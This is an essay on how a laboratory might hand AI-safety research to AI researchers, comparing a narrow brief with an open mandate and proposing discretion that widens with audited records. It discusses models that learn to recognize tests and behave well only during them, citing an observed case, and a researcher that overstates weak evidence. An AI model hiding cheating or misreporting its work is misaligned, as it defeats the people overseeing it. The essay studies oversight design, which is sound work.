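Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether training a model not to cheat makes it honest or only better at hiding its cheating. The laboratory could give this question to an AI researcher in either of two forms.

| | Project brief | Open mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compare how often one named model cheats on 200 set tasks before and after a given kind of training | Find out whether training against cheating makes models honest |
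| Time | Two weeks | Six months, with a fixed budget |
| What the AI decides | How to run the training and the tests | Which models and methods to use, what counts as honesty, and whether to change the question |
| What the laboratory must judge at the start | Whether cheating on these tasks is a good measure of dishonesty | Whether the AI will use its freedom well and report disappointing results |
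| What the reviewer must judge at the end | Whether the figures are correct and the AI kept to the rules | Whether the conclusion follows, whether abandoned ideas had a fair test, and whether any change of question was an improvement |

Suppose the project finds that cheating fell from 20 percent of the 200 tasks to 2 percent. A competent reviewer can rerun the tests and estimate that the true rate is probably between 0.5 and 5 percent. But the figures would look the same if the model had learned to recognize tests and behave well during them. This is a realistic worry, because METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. In that case, the AI researcher would have done what the laboratory asked, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the brief.

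Under the open mandate, a good researcher would notice that the model might recognize a test, and would look for evidence that doesn't depend on catching it cheating, perhaps by studying its internal workings. A poor one might run ten versions of the same test, find the same fall in cheating each time and present the results as proof of honesty. The poor researcher's report could look more convincing because it would have more data. To tell the two apart, the reviewer has to notice that all ten studies assume the model can't recognize a test. The reviewer also has to ask what the researcher tried and dropped, which the final report may not mention.

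The brief therefore requires good judgment before the work starts, while the mandate requires it at the end, when there is much more to assess. A laboratory that can't judge the final report could still issue the mandate and use the result as a source of ideas to test in narrower projects.

### Discretion that widens with a checked record

Laboratories can change from one form to the other over time. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which AI systems do fairly open-ended research while people set the targets and decide what the results mean. In a later stage, the systems propose their own research directions and measures, and people evaluate the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. A laboratory could move from the first stage to the second in steps, basing each step on a record that people have checked.

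| What the AI may decide | What people still decide | Evidence for taking the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The question and the measure of success | Results hold up on tests the AI hasn't seen |
| Hypotheses and experiments | The question and what the results mean | Audits find few unfair tests or overstated claims |
| Questions within a topic | The topic, the budget and what the AI may access | Experts find its choices sound, and later results support them |

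Audits would have to cover abandoned lines of work as well as finished papers, but people wouldn't have to approve every step in advance. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which research continues while people evaluate it, and they intervene only when they find a problem. He distinguishes this from a full hand-over, in which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the work safe or good.

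The number of audits needed to establish trust is a practical limit. If auditors check $n$ randomly chosen pieces of work and find no serious errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below $3/n$. Sixty clean audits would put that bound at 5 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300. If the developer replaces the model after 75 days, that means four audits a day. This assumes that auditors catch every serious error, which is least likely for conceptual work.

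Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the load by having an AI periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to check. Another AI would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from these studies, to test whether they had left out anything important.

Each new model would need to earn its discretion again, but a laboratory could speed this up by rerunning the audited tasks and comparing the new model's decisions with the old one's. It would need to keep some tasks secret and add new ones, so that a later model couldn't have learned the answers in training. A laboratory could also let a model with an excellent scientific record choose its own questions and experiments without giving it wider access to outside systems, such as the internet.
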